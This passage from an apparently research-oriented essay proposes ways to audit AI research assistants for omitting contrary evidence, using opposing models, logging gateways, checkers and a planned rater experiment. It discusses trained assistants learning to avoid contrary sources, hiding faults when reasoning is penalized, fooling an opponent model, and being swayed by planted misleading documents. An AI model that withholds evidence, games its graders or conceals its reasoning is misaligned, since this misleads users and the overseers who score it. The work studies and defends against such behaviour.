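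But the opponent may share the assistant's blind spots. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of one model argue about whether evidence supported a claim. The panel scored 8.5 points higher than a single, different model on one dataset and 4.4 points lower on another, and the second round of argument added little that was new. Pavlíček and colleagues gave every system the same evidence on 300 claims. One small model judged 186 correctly. A majority vote over five of its attempts got 196 right, and using the system of opposing roles to correct its verdicts got 195 with a similar amount of computation. Using an auditor from a different model family didn't make the errors more independent.

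Assigning opposing roles therefore seems to add little when everyone reads the same material. In the drug example, the opponent has read 34 pages that the rater hasn't, so it can add more. But the rater should still read a few pages that the opponent didn't flag, and the checker should sometimes plant a contrary page to measure how often the opponent misses one.

An opponent can also mislead the rater with a bad source. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding one misleading document raised the share of reports endorsing a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. The opponent should have to quote passages that software can verify, and the assistant should get a chance to reply.

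Evidence also doesn't help if the judge ignores it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges listed the evidence on both sides before ruling on a claim. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed opposing evidence in 18 of the 27 cases where it gave a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. Raters should therefore have to accept or reject each flagged passage, and give a reason, before they score the answer.

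### Penalties that teach the assistant to avoid evidence

An assistant that loses points for leaving out contrary pages may learn not to open them. The opponent's own searches make this riskier, because they can expose an obvious search that the assistant skipped. Penalizing written reasoning can teach a model to hide its faults, as in Google's training run, so raters should use drafts and reasoning to investigate an answer but never to lower its score. An answer should also never lose more points for mentioning a contrary page than for omitting it. The assistant could still learn to fool this particular opponent, so auditors who play no part in training should test it from time to time.

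A less adversarial method may achieve much of the same result. Singha Roy and colleagues gave assistants the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either the documents or the instructions alone helped much less. Any system of adversarial requests should have to outperform this method before anyone funds it.

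### Privacy and rights that nobody uses

Records from real conversations raise the same privacy problem as ChatGPT's logs. Questions written for evaluation are the safest place to start because they expose no user. For real conversations, the operator should ask for consent and release as little as possible. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event separately, so an auditor can read three events out of a thousand without access to the rest. But this works only if the operator chooses which keys to release, because a court that compelled the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch would expose every event in the batch.

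Raters may also ignore the records. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The click rate on references was about 12% for ChatGPT and lower for the others, yet the students were mostly satisfied with the answers. Experts may not check much more carefully. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

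The protocol therefore can't depend on a rater's curiosity. The opposing model should make its requests automatically for every answer, and the operator should pay raters for the time they need to rule on those requests.

### Where the comparison with lawsuits fails

A manufacturer that hides evidence can lose money, but a model has no assets, so financial penalties have to fall on the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that whoever runs a recorder could put up a deposit, which anyone who proved fraud could claim.

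The operator may also control both sides. The bakery and the oven manufacturer hire separate lawyers, whereas one AI company can train the assistant, supply the opposing model, pay the raters and keep the logs. This may do little harm when the company is testing its own product, since it usually wants to find faults before its customers do. But when it publishes the scores or sends them to a regulator, it benefits from looking good, so outsiders should run the gateway, the opponent and the checker. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but raters also need a right to see the records.

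Reading about a sanction can deter a company that has never been punished, but a model in training changes mainly through the scores its own answers receive. A severe penalty that raters almost never apply will therefore teach it very little, and frequent small penalties should work better. Mistaken penalties also have a larger effect than they would in court, because training repeats them. If the checker often penalizes complete answers, the assistant may learn to fill every answer with pointless caveats.

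### An experiment to compare the options

Researchers could test the protocol on the medical questions that Xiao and colleagues used, which come from MS2, a benchmark based on systematic reviews. The 200 test questions have 3,169 candidate studies in total, and the dataset includes the direction of each study's finding. An assistant would answer by searching this fixed collection through a logging gateway. For half the answers, the researchers would instruct it to leave out contrary studies that it had read. They would then randomly assign raters to one of three conditions and give them all the same time per answer.

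| Condition | What the rater gets |
|---|---|
| Candor alone | The answer, its citations, and the assistant's reply when the rater asks what it left out |
| Automatic index | The same, plus an index of everything retrieved and access to the pages |
| Adversarial requests | The same, plus an opposing model, a log of withheld items and a neutral checker |

In the last two conditions, a researcher playing the operator would also withhold some contrary studies and give false reasons, which the earlier debate and auditing experiments didn't test. The study would mainly measure how often raters caught an omission, how often they wrongly flagged a complete answer as incomplete, and what each correct detection cost. Distinguishing a 75% detection rate from an 85% one would take about 250 incomplete answers per condition. An extra group should use the opposing model's budget for repeated checks by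 a single model, since voting did just as well in the fact-checking study.

A second stage would train three copies of the same assistant, each on the scores from one condition, and test them on new questions. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) offers a suitable measure of whether an answer openly mentions that its sources conflict or quietly picks a side. The researchers should also count how many contrary studies each copy retrieves. If the copy trained with adversarial requests leaves out fewer studies but also retrieves fewer contrary ones, it has probably learned not to look for them.
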